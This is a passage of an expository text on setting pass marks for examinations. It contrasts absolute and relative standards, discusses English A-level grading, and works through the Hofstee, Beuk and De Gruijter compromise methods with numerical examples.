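The comparison with a legal trial is limited. A fair trial can still convict an innocent person, because there is a fact about who committed the crime. If there is no such fact about the pass mark, two sound procedures can produce different marks without either being mistaken, even though the same candidate may pass under one and fail under the other.

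Evidence can still show that a particular mark is unreasonable, even if nobody knows the true cut score. New Jersey tried a method that sets the mark at the score separating pupils whom teachers consider competent from those they don't. On an eleventh-grade mathematics test meant to find pupils without basic skills, this method produced a mark that every pupil passed.

### Where judges get their idea of competence

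A panel that never sees a test result still relies on comparisons between people. Shepard remarks that nobody would have called Einstein a genius if everyone could easily work out the theory of relativity. The minimum expected of a doctor also depends on what other doctors have managed to learn. A judge asked to imagine a barely competent nurse will think of nurses they have trained or worked with, and a judge from a leading hospital may have met few weak ones.

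*Setting Standards and Living with Them* (Shepard, 1976) recommended giving judges results from a representative group, since their own experience may have been with unusual students. It describes how Michigan officials called certain reading and mathematics objectives "minimal" although no school district in the state attained them. Some of those districts regularly did very well on other tests. Shepard's 1980 review reports a similar problem in professional examinations, quoting specialists who had often seen expert committees set levels that would fail more than half the candidates, all of whom had completed accredited training and supervised fieldwork.

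These cases are also evidence against the idea that absolute standards are only hidden norms. If the judges had simply reproduced what was normal, their standards would not have been so far from it. Judges start from people they have known and add a view of what people ought to know. Shepard considers their freedom to assert "what should be rather than what is" a strength of the method.

A state can still abandon an absolute standard because of its pass rate. Georgia set a pass mark for teachers at the least a teacher could know, then lowered it by three standard errors (a generous allowance for the test's imprecision). Too few candidates passed to fill the available jobs, so the state replaced the mark with one that passed the number it wanted. Compromise methods include the failure rate in the calculation from the start.

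### A levels in England

A levels are the subject examinations that English pupils usually take at about 18 to qualify for university. Newton (2011), in *A level pass rates and the enduring myth of norm-referencing*, shows that a common account of their grading is wrong. According to that account, the examining boards gave each grade to a fixed share of candidates until 1987, when they began to match grades to the quality of the work. A government curriculum body gave this account in a 1996 press release.

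The exam boards' pass rates don't look like quotas. In 1980 the Cambridge board passed 85% of its candidates in German, 68% in economics and 73% in chemistry, while another board passed 44% in chemistry. Cambridge's pass rate in Latin fell from 84% to 72% between 1970 and 1972. The belief that boards used quotas is understandable, because in 1960 an official council suggested that about 10% of candidates should get an A and 70% should pass, and the national pass rate then stayed fairly steady until the early 1980s.

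Newton considers whether the boards might together have aimed for a national pass rate of 70%, with abler groups getting more of the passes. Nobody had collated the data needed to test this fully, but the boards denied using quotas, and Newton knows of no decision to abandon such a policy when pass rates began to rise. The 1987 reform mainly widened grade C, which had covered only about 10% of candidates, and didn't change how the boards set the pass mark.

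The boards have always used what Newton calls attainment-referencing, and they didn't switch to written criteria. A candidate gets the grade that the same overall level of attainment earned in earlier years, and strength in one part of the syllabus can make up for weakness in another. No written description is precise enough to define that level, so examiners use old scripts as examples of it.

*Maintaining Standards*, Newton's report for the examinations regulator Ofqual, describes the procedure for setting a grade boundary. After the examination, senior examiners read scripts at several marks, such as 118 to 122, and look for the mark at which the work most resembles earlier work at the boundary. Their judgment isn't very precise, so the boards also follow a rule of thumb that a similar group of candidates should have a similar pass rate. Two British writers defended this rule in 1928 by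 saying that candidates are not like a fruit crop, which may suffer a blight in any one year. Like relative marks, the rule relies on the difficulty of examinations varying more than the ability of candidates. In 1951 one board would apply it only if a subject had many hundreds of candidates from a wide area and there was no reason to think that the kind of candidate was changing.

More recently the boards have adjusted the expected pass rate for candidates' results in earlier examinations. Suppose last year's candidates fell into three groups:

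| Earlier results | Pass rate last year | Share of candidates last year | Share this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 30% | 40% |
| Middle | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 15% |

Last year 74% passed. If each group does as well as before, 77.8% should pass this year, so the examiners start with the mark that would produce that rate. They may recommend a different mark if they can justify it. This is not a quota, because the expected rate depends on the candidates' earlier results. But if this year's pupils learned more during the course, examiners relying only on the statistics would take their higher marks as a sign of an easier paper. Pass rates have tended to level off when the boards relied more on statistics and to rise when they relied more on examiners.

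The "comparable outcomes" approach applies the same statistics when a syllabus changes. The first pupils to take a new course usually do worse, because their teachers are still learning how to teach it. If this lowers everyone's score by 5 marks, the boards lower a grade boundary from 60 to 55, so that pupils get similar grades to those that pupils with similar earlier results got the year before. Ofqual's *Setting GCSE, AS and A Level Grade Standards* (2015) defends this on utilitarian grounds as the fairest way to treat most candidates.

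For that year, the boards knowingly let a grade stand for somewhat less knowledge, because universities and employers will compare these pupils with those who took the old course.

### What still separates the two kinds of standard

Hambleton and two colleagues objected to California's 50th percentile pass mark because a candidate's result would depend on who else took the test. Shepard answered that the percentile came from a representative sample of final-year pupils, so the mark didn't change with the ability of the candidates at a given sitting. The examiners had used a comparison to choose the mark, but afterwards it worked as an absolute standard.

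Once the examiners have chosen the rule, absolute and relative standards still differ in whether the pass mark would change if all the other candidates did better on the same paper.

| Pass mark | Source of the level | Does it rise if the others do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff panel that sees no results | Judges' idea of a barely competent candidate | No |
| California's early-leaving examination | Median of a sample of final-year pupils | No |
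| A-level grade boundary | Work at earlier boundaries and earlier pass rates | Partly, through the statistics |
| "The lowest 10% fail" | A chosen failure rate | Yes |

Only a fixed pass mark allows everyone to pass or everyone to fail. The distinction between absolute and relative standards therefore matters for a licence, even if the fixed mark was originally set by comparing candidates.

Even an absolute pass mark has to change eventually, because the minimum a doctor needs to know changes as medicine does. Licensing bodies then have to convene new panels, whose judges have worked with more recent colleagues. If each panel bases its idea of competence on what has become normal, the standard will rise or fall with the profession much as a relative one would, but only when a new panel sets the mark.

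## The Hofstee method, step by step

When an absolute pass mark fails too many candidates, examiners often lower it until the failure rate looks acceptable, as Georgia did with its teachers. Korte's (1987) dissertation on high-school graduation tests, *A Comparison of Four Methods for Setting C min. and C max*, warns that such adjustments may be unsystematic, which supports Glass's charge of arbitrariness. In Willem Hofstee's method, judges instead say in advance which pass marks and failure rates they could accept, and examiners use a fixed rule to calculate the mark once the results are in.

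### Hofstee's case for compromise

Hofstee made the argument in a 1983 chapter, *The case for compromise in educational selection and grading*. Cizek quotes its starting point, that decisions about passing rest on "two classes of premises, one political and the other cognitive". The cognitive premises concern what candidates need to know, and the political ones concern how many failures are acceptable to the people who run, pay for and rely on an examination.

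American graduation tests show why the political premises matter. According to Korte, the movement for these tests came partly from communities that thought too many pupils were graduating without sufficient skills. These communities would probably have rejected a pass mark that everyone met, while others would have rejected one that nobody met. So there was a range of tolerable failure rates before anybody had written a question, and there is usually a range of defensible pass marks too.

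Hofstee had in mind an institution that is setting a pass mark for the first time and has no agreed information about how hard the test is, how good the course was or how much the students prepared. If scores are low, the examiners can't tell whether the test was hard or the candidates were weak. A pass mark between the fixed one and the relative one limits the error in either case.

This reason is weaker once better evidence exists. Bandaranayake cites De Gruijter, who devised another compromise method, as advising that an examining body set a mark by judgment only once and then use shared questions to carry it over to later papers. Even so, established examinations also use Hofstee's method. The Medical Council of Canada's *Technical report on the 2025 standard-setting exercise for the MCCQE Part I* (2025), which covers an examination for doctors, includes a form for recording the Hofstee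 score in each round.

### Four questions and a line

Each judge answers four questions. Korte takes the wording from Shepard:

- What score is high enough to show mastery, even if every candidate reached it? This is the highest acceptable cut score, c_max.
- What score is low enough that everyone below it should surely fail, even if that were every candidate? This is the lowest acceptable cut score, c_min.
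- What is the highest acceptable failure rate, f_max?
- What is the lowest acceptable failure rate, f_min?

The first two questions ask for judgments about knowledge alone, and tell the judge to disregard the failure rate. (It is easy to confuse them, and Cizek's module attaches the labels the wrong way round.)

Different people can answer the two pairs of questions. Korte had teachers supply the scores and the school district's superintendent supply the failure rates. The superintendent's answers depended on what counted as failing: on the reading test, 15% to 35% of ninth-graders could fail at the first attempt, but at most 10% of pupils could still be failing at the end of school after remedial teaching. Panel members asked only for an "acceptable failure rate" may therefore answer different questions, some about first attempts and others about final results. Bandaranayake reports a study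 in which judges felt uncomfortable estimating acceptable failure rates.

The organisers then average each of the four answers over all judges. Suppose the averages are 50 and 65 marks for the cut score and 5% and 25% for the failure rate. On a chart with cut scores along the bottom and failure rates up the side, they draw a straight line from (c_min, f_max), here (50, 25%), to (c_max, f_min), here (65, 5%). The pass mark is the score at which this line crosses the failure curve.

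It may seem odd to pair the lowest mark with the highest failure rate. But the judges would lower the mark to 50 only if even that mark failed a quarter of the candidates, and they would raise it to 65 only if even then no more than 5% failed. The points in between trade one concern against the other at a constant rate. The equation of the line is

f = f_max − (f_max − f_min) × (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min).

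With the numbers above, the line falls by 20 percentage points over 15 marks, or 1.33 points per mark. Suppose 13% of candidates score below 55 and 17% score below 58. Between those scores, the failure curve rises by 4 points over 3 marks, which is also 1.33 points per mark. At 55, the line is at 18.3% and the curve is at 13%, a gap of 5.3 points. The gap closes by 2.67 points per mark, so the line and curve meet after 2 marks, at 57.0, where 15.7% of candidates fail.

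Real scores produce a failure curve that rises in steps. Masters and Al-Wardy (2021), in *Designing and developing an app to perform Hofstee cut-off calculations*, join the points of the curve with short straight lines and check each line for a crossing. Hofstee published a calculation in 1977, in a Dutch article whose title means "the standard setting problem resolved", but many users still read the mark from a hand-drawn chart. In one example, ten hand-drawn attempts put the mark between 37 and 38, and the calculation gave 37.62.

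Masters and Al-Wardy also print the answers of five judges for a class of 181 students.

| Acceptable limit | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mark | 50 | 44 | 41 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Highest mark | 60 | 56 | 52 | 54 | 53 | 55 |
| Lowest failure rate | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Highest failure rate | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 7% |

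The line crosses the failure curve at 53.8, where about 3.5% of the students fail. Some researchers prefer medians to averages because one extreme judge affects a median less. Here, using medians would lower the mark only slightly, to about 53.5.

However, averaging hid the fact that neither Judge 3's nor Judge 4's answers would have produced a pass mark on their own. Judge 3 would accept no pass mark above 52 and no failure rate below 4%, but fewer than 4% of the students scored below 52. Judge 4 wanted at least 5% to fail at a pass mark no higher than 54, which was also impossible.

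### An easier and a harder test

Suppose the test in the first example had been 5 marks easier or harder for everyone, and that the failure curve had the same slope throughout.

| | 5 marks easier | Original test | 5 marks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstee mark | 59.5 | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| Failure rate at that mark | 12.3% | 15.7% | 19.0% |
| Failure rate at a fixed mark of 57 | 9.0% | 15.7% | 22.3% |
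| Mark that always fails 15.7% | 62 | 57 | 52 |

On the harder test, the right mark for equally able candidates is 52, so Hofstee's mark is 2.5 too high. Weaker candidates taking the original test would produce the same scores, but the right mark would then be 57, and Hofstee's would be 2.5 too low. A fixed mark and a relative mark are each exactly right in one of these cases and off by 5 in the other.

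How far the pass mark moves depends on the slopes of the failure curve and the line. Let s be the number of percentage points by which the failure curve rises per mark, and let m be the number by which the line falls per mark, which is (f_max − f_min)/(c_max − c_min). If the test becomes d marks harder, the Hofstee mark falls by d × s/(s + m). In the example, s and m are equal, so the mark falls by half of d. Fixed and relative marks are the two extreme cases of Hofstee's method. If the judges agree on a single acceptable mark, the line is vertical and the pass mark is fixed. If they agree on a single acceptable failure rate, the line is flat and the pass mark is relative, falling by the full d marks.

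The judges therefore choose a mixture of the two standards whenever they choose their bounds, probably without realising it. Here are three panels whose marks almost coincide on the original test:

| Acceptable marks | Acceptable failure rates | Mark on the original test | Mark on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 65 | 5% to 25% | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| 55 to 59 | 5% to 25% | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| 50 to 65 | 14% to 18% | 57.3 | 53.1 |

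When the test becomes harder, the pass mark falls by 1.1 for the second panel, which has a firm view of the score, and by 4.2 for the third, which has a firm view of the failure rate.

Which panel is right depends on how much difficulty and ability vary from year to year. If difficulty typically varies by 6 marks and average ability by 2, the pass mark should follow nine-tenths of any change in scores, as calculated earlier for the best mixture. In this example, that would require failure-rate bounds only about 2 points apart. But none of the four questions is about variation between years. A panel may give a narrow range because its members feel strongly about failures, which is not evidence that candidates are equally able every year.

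The mixture also depends on the candidates' scores. When many are close to the pass mark, the failure curve is steep there, so s is large and the method behaves more like a relative standard.

### When the line misses the curve

The line and the failure curve can cross only if no more than f_max of the candidates score below c_min and at least f_min of them score below c_max. If 30% score below 50 in the first example, the curve is already above the line's highest point, 25%, and from there the curve can only rise while the line falls. If only 2% score below 65, the curve is still below the line's lowest point, 5%, where the line ends. The method produces no mark in either case. Wyse and Babcock, who investigated the problem in a 2017 publication, call these "undefined cut scores".

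The judges' answers contradict one another for these candidates. The judges said that everyone who scores below 50 should fail, even if that were the whole group, but also that no more than 25% should fail. Both conditions can be met if no more than 25% score below 50. If 30% do, the examiners have to give up one of them.

Korte ran into this problem with real candidates. Subject teachers set the score bounds using a version of the Angoff method. For every question, they estimated the chance that a typical student with ninth-grade skills would answer correctly, then did the same for twelfth-grade skills. The two totals became c_min and c_max. The line did not cross the failure curve on any of the three tests.

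| | Reading | Mathematics | Reference skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable marks | 24 to 28 | 40 to 44 | 37 to 41 |
| Acceptable failure rates | 15% to 35% | 15% to 49% | 15% to 35% |
| Average score of ninth-graders | 21.1 | 31.6 | 34.4 |

The average ninth-grader scored below the level the teachers expected of a typical student with ninth-grade skills, even though the teachers had seen how pupils did on each question in a trial of the tests. Like the Michigan officials whose "minimal" objectives no district met, the teachers seem to have described what pupils ought to know.

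Korte considered four solutions. The table shows the pass mark each gives, first in the example where 30% score below 50 and then for the ninth-graders.

| Fallback rule | Example | Reading | Mathematics | Reference skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lowest acceptable mark | 50.0 (30% fail) | 24 | 40 | 37 |
| Keep the highest acceptable failure rate | 46.3 (25% fail) | 18 | 31 | 31 |
| Extend the line until it meets the curve | 48.1 (27.5% fail) | 21 | 38 | 35 |
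| Raise the highest acceptable failure rate | 52.7 (33.6% fail) | 25 | 41 | 38 |

In the example, the last row raises f_max from 25% to 40%. Korte raised it to 75% for reading and reference skills and to 80% for mathematics, so the values were no longer based on anything the superintendent had said.

The choice of fallback can matter more than the rest of the procedure. In mathematics the four marks range from 31 to 41, while the judges' own range was only 4 marks wide. The first two rules also force the choice that the compromise was supposed to avoid, since one keeps only the absolute judgment and the other only the relative one. Extending the line breaks both limits, but each by a smaller amount. Korte used this rule as a compromise between the two when the line missed the curve in later parts of the study.

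Shepard's wording favours keeping the lowest acceptable mark. A judge who has said that everyone below c_min should fail, "even if every student scored below it", has already considered the case in which many fail. The question about failure rates has no similar clause. With a looser wording, such as Masters and Al-Wardy's "lowest possible score", neither answer has priority, and the panel should agree on a fallback rule before it sees the results, because choosing the rule afterwards would amount to choosing the mark.

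The same reasoning applies when a test turns out to be easy. If only 2% score below 65, a pass mark of 65 is consistent with the judges' view that this score shows mastery even if everyone reaches it. To fail 5%, the examiners would have to fail some candidates who scored 65 or more. On a licensing examination, they would be turning away people whom the panel considers competent, just to meet a quota. Setting f_min at zero removes the conflict. Burr and colleagues draw the standard Hofstee chart this way because all the candidates could deserve to pass.

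### Where the score bounds come from

Hofstee did not specify how judges should set c_min and c_max, so Korte compared four methods on the same tests. One used the Angoff ratings, and another asked teachers Hofstee's two score questions directly. For the other two, teachers sorted their own pupils into those who had mastered the skills, those who had not and borderline cases. One of these methods used the average score of the non-masters as the lower bound and that of the masters as the upper bound. The other used the average score of the borderline pupils as the lower bound and one standard deviation above it as the upper bound.

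The table gives each set of bounds and the mark it produced for the ninth-graders. An asterisk means the line missed the curve and Korte extended it.

| Source of the bounds | Reading | Mathematics | Reference skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff ratings | 24–28: mark 21* | 40–44: mark 38* | 37–41: mark 35* |
| Direct questions | 15–25: mark 17 | 35–44: mark 33* | 22–38: mark 28 |
| Masters and non-masters | 18–25: mark 18 | 22–37: mark 27 | 30–39: mark 31 |
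| Borderline pupils | 20–26: mark 19* | 29–37: mark 30 | 33–43: mark 32* |

The acceptable failure rates were the same throughout, yet the mathematics pass mark varied from 27 to 38. According to the failure rates read off the two lines, a mark of 27 fails a little over a third of the pupils and a mark of 38 fails about two-thirds. The line missed the curve on at least one test for three of the four sources, so the problem wasn't limited to the Angoff ratings.

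Direct questions are the simplest to ask, but the results depend heavily on who answers. For the reading test, four teachers gave highest acceptable pass marks ranging from 25 to 27, while their lowest acceptable pass marks ranged from 10 to 22. With so few judges, replacing one could shift the average considerably.

Another procedure uses the lowest and highest of the judges' Angoff marks as the bounds. Korte objects that this gives unusual judges too much influence. Cizek prints ratings by 13 judges that illustrate the problem. In the second round, the judges' averages ran from 63% to 79%, so those would be the bounds. The next most lenient judge averaged 69%, so removing the most lenient judge would raise the lowest acceptable mark by 6 points but the panel's average by less than 1 point.

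The medical school of the University of Calgary starts from a mark based on past absolute standards and sets the bounds one standard error of measurement above and below it. The standard error is SD × √(1 − reliability), where reliability measures how consistently the test ranks candidates, from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 10, a reliability of 0.84 and a starting mark of 60, the standard error is 4 and the bounds are 56 and 64. This avoids asking the judges more questions, but the bounds no longer reflect the judges' uncertainty. A very reliable test has a narrow range even if the judges are unsure about the right level of competence.

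### Large changes in the bounds, small changes in the mark

*Modelling the Hofstee method reveals problems* (2014), by Tavakol and Dennick, criticises the method because the judges' judgements have too little effect on the pass mark. Large changes in the acceptable marks and failure rates moved the pass mark by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

The first example behaves in the same way. If the judges raise their highest acceptable mark from 65 to 75, the pass mark rises from 57.0 to 58.8. If they instead raise their highest acceptable failure rate from 25% to 35%, the pass mark rises to 58.6. Moving one end of the line moves its middle by much less, and the pass mark rises less still because the failure curve slopes in the opposite direction to the line.

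Korte had found the same property in 1987 and regarded it as a strength, calling the marks robust. In one comparison, widening the bounds for the reading test from 18–25 to 9–34 lowered the pass mark only from 18 to 17. Widening those for mathematics from 22–37 to 11–41 lowered it from 27 to 26. This robustness is a merit if the judges' answers are rough guesses, because an odd guess then does little harm. But if the answers are considered views, a judge who gives way by 10 marks in discussion can reasonably expect the result to change by more than 2.

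A small change in the pass mark can also affect a noticeable number of people. In the example, raising the mark from 57.0 to 58.8 raises the failure rate from 15.7% to 18.0%, or 7 more failures among 300 candidates. Korte likewise found that relatively small changes in the mark changed failure rates greatly.

The pass mark does change when both score bounds move in the same direction. If the judges raise both by 10 marks, to 60 and 75, the pass mark rises by 5 to 62.0 and 22.3% fail. This is why Korte's four sources gave such different results, even though widening the bounds made almost no difference. The Angoff ratings put both bounds high, and the averages of masters and non-masters put them lower. For the current year's mark, a panel should therefore worry less about the exact width of its range than about whether the whole range is too high or too low. The width matters more when the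 panel reuses the same bounds on later tests, because it determines how far the mark will move.

### A version tied to the median

Burr and colleagues responded with a modified method, which they tried on examinations at Nottingham's medical school. It replaces the judges' four answers with fixed rules. The acceptable failure rate runs from 0% to 100%, and the lowest acceptable mark is 0. The highest acceptable mark, c_max, is 20 percentage marks below the group's median score, or 60, whichever is lower. The line's equation becomes f = 100 × (1 − c/c_max), with f in per cent.

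With these bounds the line always meets the failure curve, because the failure rate can't be above 100% at one end or below 0% at the other. If everyone scores at least c_max, everyone passes.

One optional module had 29 students and a median of 78%, so c_max was 58. The line crossed the curve at 52.83. Burr and colleagues rounded this down to 52, which meant that the two students with 50% failed, and then rescaled the scores so that 52 became 40, the university's official pass mark.

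In this version the pass mark responds much more to a change in c_max. On 15 examinations, raising c_max by 10 marks raised the pass mark by 5.4 to 8.5 marks. Few students fail, so the curve crosses the line near the line's lower end, and the pass mark moves with that end when c_max changes.

The modification also makes the method less of a compromise. Suppose a test is 8 marks harder, so that the median in the module falls from 78 to 70 and c_max from 58 to 50. If the failure curve rises by 1 percentage point per mark, the pass mark falls by 7.5 marks, from 52.8 to 45.3, so the standard is almost relative. The ceiling of 60 applies only when the median is above 80, and the pass mark then follows changes in the scores less closely.

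Under a relative standard, students could agree to work less and so lower the pass mark. Burr and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a large group, and add that the sloping line would counter it by failing more students as the pass mark falls. But this protection is slight. If all the students in the last example had scored 8 marks lower by working less, the failure rate would have risen only from 8.9% to 9.4%.

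So the method needs successive groups of students to be about equally able. Burr and colleagues checked this with 31 questions that had appeared in several years' examinations. Three to six groups of 237 to 263 first-year students had answered each question. The share of students choosing a given correct answer varied between groups by 3.8% of that share, on average. If three-quarters of a group of 250 answer correctly, chance alone would produce a variation of about 3.7%. The groups therefore seem to have been very similar, unlike the two at Leeds.

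Burr and colleagues first compared the new marks with the school's existing ones, which came from a fixed 40% after a correction for guessing. On ten undergraduate examinations, the median pass mark was 56.0% under the new method and 57.1% under the old one. The median failure rates were 2.3% and 3.25%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The results agreed partly because the researchers had chosen the gap of 20 marks to produce failure rates similar to those of the old method, which experience had taught them to find acceptable. Judgments about tolerable failure rates therefore still affect the pass mark through the size of the gap. The reduced variation in failure rates is more informative. The middle half of them ranged from 1.3% to 3.9% under the new method, compared with 1.4% to 7.2% under the old one.

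The method also sets a boundary for excellent work at 10 marks above the median or at 85, whichever is lower. Under the correction for guessing, the median share of students rated excellent had been 55.3%. The new boundary reduced it to 24.7%. This was intended, because Burr and colleagues had looked for a rule that would normally put the share between 5% and 30%.

Ebel's method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance, provides a separate check because the judges set the pass mark without using the group's median. On one first-year examination with 262 students, one student failed under Ebel's pass mark and three failed under the modified Hofstee mark. Burr and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9998 between the students' final marks under the two methods. This correlation is weak evidence about the pass marks, because both methods rescale the same raw scores and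 would rank the students in the same order wherever the pass mark was.

Ten final-year examinations over five years, each with more than 300 students, give better evidence. For these, the researchers had to set c_max at 15 marks below the median instead of 20. They found no significant difference between the two methods in the pass marks or in the number of failures. Ten pairs of marks are too few to rule out a modest difference, and an average difference near zero can hide larger ones on particular papers. The gap between the median and c_max was 10 marks for a master's course with a higher official pass mark, and Burr and colleagues advise anyone who adopts the method to test different gaps first.

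They don't propose the Hofstee method as a replacement for an absolute standard where an examination has to establish that candidates have clearly defined competencies. For high-stakes clinical examinations, they suggest running it after a panel has set the mark. If the two marks differ widely, the examiners can investigate whether the judges misjudged the paper or the students were unlike those of earlier years.

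## The Beuk and De Gruijter methods

Hofstee's judges give the lowest and highest pass mark and failure rate they would accept. In 1984 Beuk, another Dutch researcher, published a method that asks each judge for only one value for each, and bases the trade-off between the two on how much the judges disagree. De Gruijter objected a year later that judges can agree on a number without being sure of it, and proposed asking them how sure they are.

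### Beuk's line

According to Cizek, each judge states the lowest percentage of marks that should earn a pass and the percentage of candidates they expect to pass. Like Hofstee, Beuk did not see setting standards as purely technical, and wrote that it "is only partly a psychometric problem".

Once the results are in, the examiners calculate the pass mark in four steps:

1. They average the judges' scores and the judges' pass rates, and plot the two averages as a point on a chart with cut scores along the bottom and pass rates up the side.
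2. They calculate the standard deviation of the scores and of the pass rates, which shows how much the judges disagree about each.
3. They draw a line through the point, with a slope equal to the standard deviation of the pass rates divided by that of the scores.
4. They find where this line crosses the actual pass-rate curve, which is 100% minus the failure curve.

Suppose the judges' pass marks average 65, with a standard deviation of 5 marks, and their pass rates average 85%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The line then has a slope of 10/5 = 2. In the examination, only 65% of candidates reach 65 marks, and the pass rate rises by 2.4 percentage points for each mark the examiners take off the pass mark.

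The judges' pass mark and expected pass rate are incompatible. If they keep the mark at 65, the pass rate is 20 points lower than they expected. To pass 85%, they would have to lower the mark by 20/2.4 = 8.3, to 56.7. Beuk's line runs down and to the left from the judges' point, so the compromise lowers both the mark and the pass rate they accept. Each time the mark drops by 1, the pass rate on the line falls by 2 points and the actual pass rate rises by 2.4, so the 20-point gap closes by 4.4 points. The line meets the curve after 4.5 marks, which gives a pass mark of 60.5 and a pass rate of 76%.

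In general, let g be the expected pass rate minus the actual pass rate at the judges' average score. If the pass-rate curve falls by s points per mark and the line rises by m points per mark, the pass mark drops by g/(s + m).

The slope is easy to invert because some descriptions, including Cizek's, refer to "the ratio" of the two standard deviations and mention the scores first. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by that of the pass rates would give a slope of 0.5 and a pass mark of 58.1 here. It would also reverse the purpose of the method by giving more weight to the judgment on which the panel disagreed more.

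### Why agreement counts as weight

When the slope is not inverted, the panel gives up the same number of standard deviations on each judgment. In the example, it gives up 4.5 marks out of a standard deviation of 5, and 9.1 percentage points out of a standard deviation of 10, which is 0.91 standard deviations in both cases. A smaller standard deviation means closer agreement, so the judges give up less on the judgment they agree on more.

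Here are the results for three panels with the same averages, 65 marks and 85%:

| Standard deviation of scores | Standard deviation of pass rates | Slope | Pass mark | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 60.5 | 76% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 62.3 | 71.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 57.3 | 83.5% |

The second panel nearly agrees on the score, so its pass mark stays closer to 65. The third nearly agrees on the pass rate, so its pass rate ends up close to 85%. As with Hofstee's line, the standard is absolute when a panel fully agrees only on the score, and relative when it fully agrees only on the pass rate.

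The slope also affects how far the pass mark falls when the test gets harder. If the test becomes d marks harder for everyone, Beuk's mark falls by d × s/(s + m), as Hofstee's does. On a test 5 marks harder, the first panel's mark would fall by 2.7 and the second panel's by 1.6. Disagreement among a few judges in one meeting therefore determines how closely the standard follows candidates' scores. That disagreement is no better a guide to variation between years than the width of Hofstee's ranges.

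Beuk's method avoids the undefined cut scores that can occur with Hofstee's, because a rising line and a falling curve always cross exactly once. But it requires some disagreement between examiners. A single examiner gives no standard deviation, and if a panel agrees completely on both numbers, both standard deviations are zero and the line's slope is undefined.

The method also raises the pass mark when more candidates pass than the judges expected. Suppose 95% of candidates had reached 65 marks, with the curve still changing by 2.4 points per mark. The pass mark would then rise to 67.3, and about 5% of candidates would fail with scores that the judges had considered good enough. Hofstee's judges can prevent this by setting the lowest acceptable failure rate at zero, but Beuk's cannot say that they would be happy with any pass rate above 85%. This is a serious drawback for a licensing examination,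 where a well-prepared group shouldn't make it harder for anyone to qualify.

### A check on an Angoff panel

Examiners often use Beuk's method to adjust the pass mark set by an Angoff panel, to correct for experts who expect too much of beginners. *What is the Beuk Compromise?*, a guide from the testing software company Assessment Systems, uses each judge's average Angoff rating as that judge's pass mark. The judges then need to answer only one more question, about the pass rate, after going through the whole test. In one hypothetical example, a panel recommends a pass mark of 82 on a test where the candidates average 63 and the judges themselves average only 75. In another, on a test with 200 marks, a pass mark of 170 would pass about 20% of candidates and one of 120 would pass about 90%, and Beuk's method sets the pass mark at about 145.

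Beuk's method only partly corrects a panel's error. When the judges' average score rises by 1 mark, the pass mark rises by m/(s + m), which is 0.45 in the first example. If that panel expects 10 marks too much of a barely competent candidate, the compromise pass mark is still 4.5 marks too high.

How well it works also depends on how the judges interpret the second question. Cizek describes the pass rate as the one a judge expects, whereas Korte describes it as the one a judge prefers. Assessment Systems asks at one point what the rate should be and at another for an estimate of it. If fewer than 85% pass, a judge who only predicted that 85% would has learned that the prediction was wrong. That may be a reason to lower the mark if the judge underestimated how hard the questions were, but not if the judge overestimated the candidates. A judge who thinks that 85% ought to pass has a reason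 to lower the mark in either case.

Leppink (2020), in *In God We Trust, All Others Bring Data*, points out that Beuk's method assumes every judge has an opinion on both questions, and objects that it relies heavily on people whose expertise nobody has tested. A judge with no real view of the pass rate will still write down a number. If several such judges choose the same round number, the method gives it a large weight because they agree.

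### Whether agreement shows importance

A statistical argument supports Beuk's use of disagreement. If the judges are independently estimating the same quantity, a wide spread in their estimates means each one is imprecise, and it makes sense to rely more on the quantity they can estimate better. But judges on a panel are rarely independent, and they may all make the same mistake.

De Gruijter objected that committee members can agree without being certain, and Korte quotes this objection and considers it justified. The members may all have similar ideas about the failure rate but have learned from experience not to trust them. They would then prefer a more absolute standard, but Beuk's method gives them a more relative one. This could be true of the third panel in the table. If its members all wrote something close to 85% because that was last year's pass rate, their near-agreement reflects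 a shared source of information, and it makes their pass mark 3 marks lower than the first panel's.

Conversely, two groups of judges may each be certain of their pass mark but disagree with each other. The standard deviation of the pass marks is then large, so the method gives less weight to the pass mark, even though it is the question all the judges feel most strongly about.

Discussion also changes the weights. Cizek prints Angoff ratings from 13 judges, whose averages had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points in the first round and 4.7 in the second. If such a panel's pass rates had a standard deviation of 10 in both rounds, the slope would rise from 1.4 to 2.1. With the example's averages and curve, the pass mark would rise from 59.8 to 60.6. The effect is under one mark, but it comes entirely from the judges moving closer together, perhaps out of politeness.

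Wyse (2020), in *A Critical Look into the Beuk Standard‐Setting Method*, tested the assumption by asking panelists directly. Besides judging the pass mark and the pass rate as usual, they gave each judgment a weight for its importance. In several cases these weights differed noticeably from the emphasis implied by the slope of Beuk's line. Wyse also used the weights to calculate alternative pass marks in two ways, one of which could move the mark further than the other, and recommends that anyone using Beuk's method consider collecting the weights.

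In the example, keeping the judges' score gives a mark of 65, and keeping their pass rate gives 56.7. Beuk's 60.5 lies 55% of the way from the first to the second, so it gives slightly more weight to the pass rate. A panel that considered the score three times as important might want to go only a quarter of the way, to 62.9, where 70% pass. Beuk's two questions give the panel no way to express that preference. The judges also can't predict the weights from their answers alone, because the weights depend on the candidates' scores too. If the pass rate changed by only 1 percentage point per mark instead of 2.4, the same answers would produce a mark one-third of the way from the judges' score to the mark that keeps their pass rate.

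Few judges asked to state a weight will have thought about how many failures are worth one mark, and their answers may depend on the wording of the question. But a panel can discuss and defend a stated weight, which it can't do with one that nobody knew they were choosing. Wyse's results are a good reason not to assume that the stated and unstated weights will match.

### De Gruijter's ellipse

De Gruijter's method, published in 1985, bases the weights on each judge's own uncertainty. In Korte's account, a judge names an ideal cut score c₀ and an ideal failure rate f₀, then says how uncertain they are about each. These uncertainties are u_c, in marks, and u_f, in percentage points, and their ratio is r = u_f/u_c.

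The method then looks for the point on the failure curve that is nearest to the ideal, measuring distance in units of uncertainty. On the chart, the points at the same distance from the ideal form an ellipse with the equation

r²(c − c₀)² + (f − f₀)² = d²,

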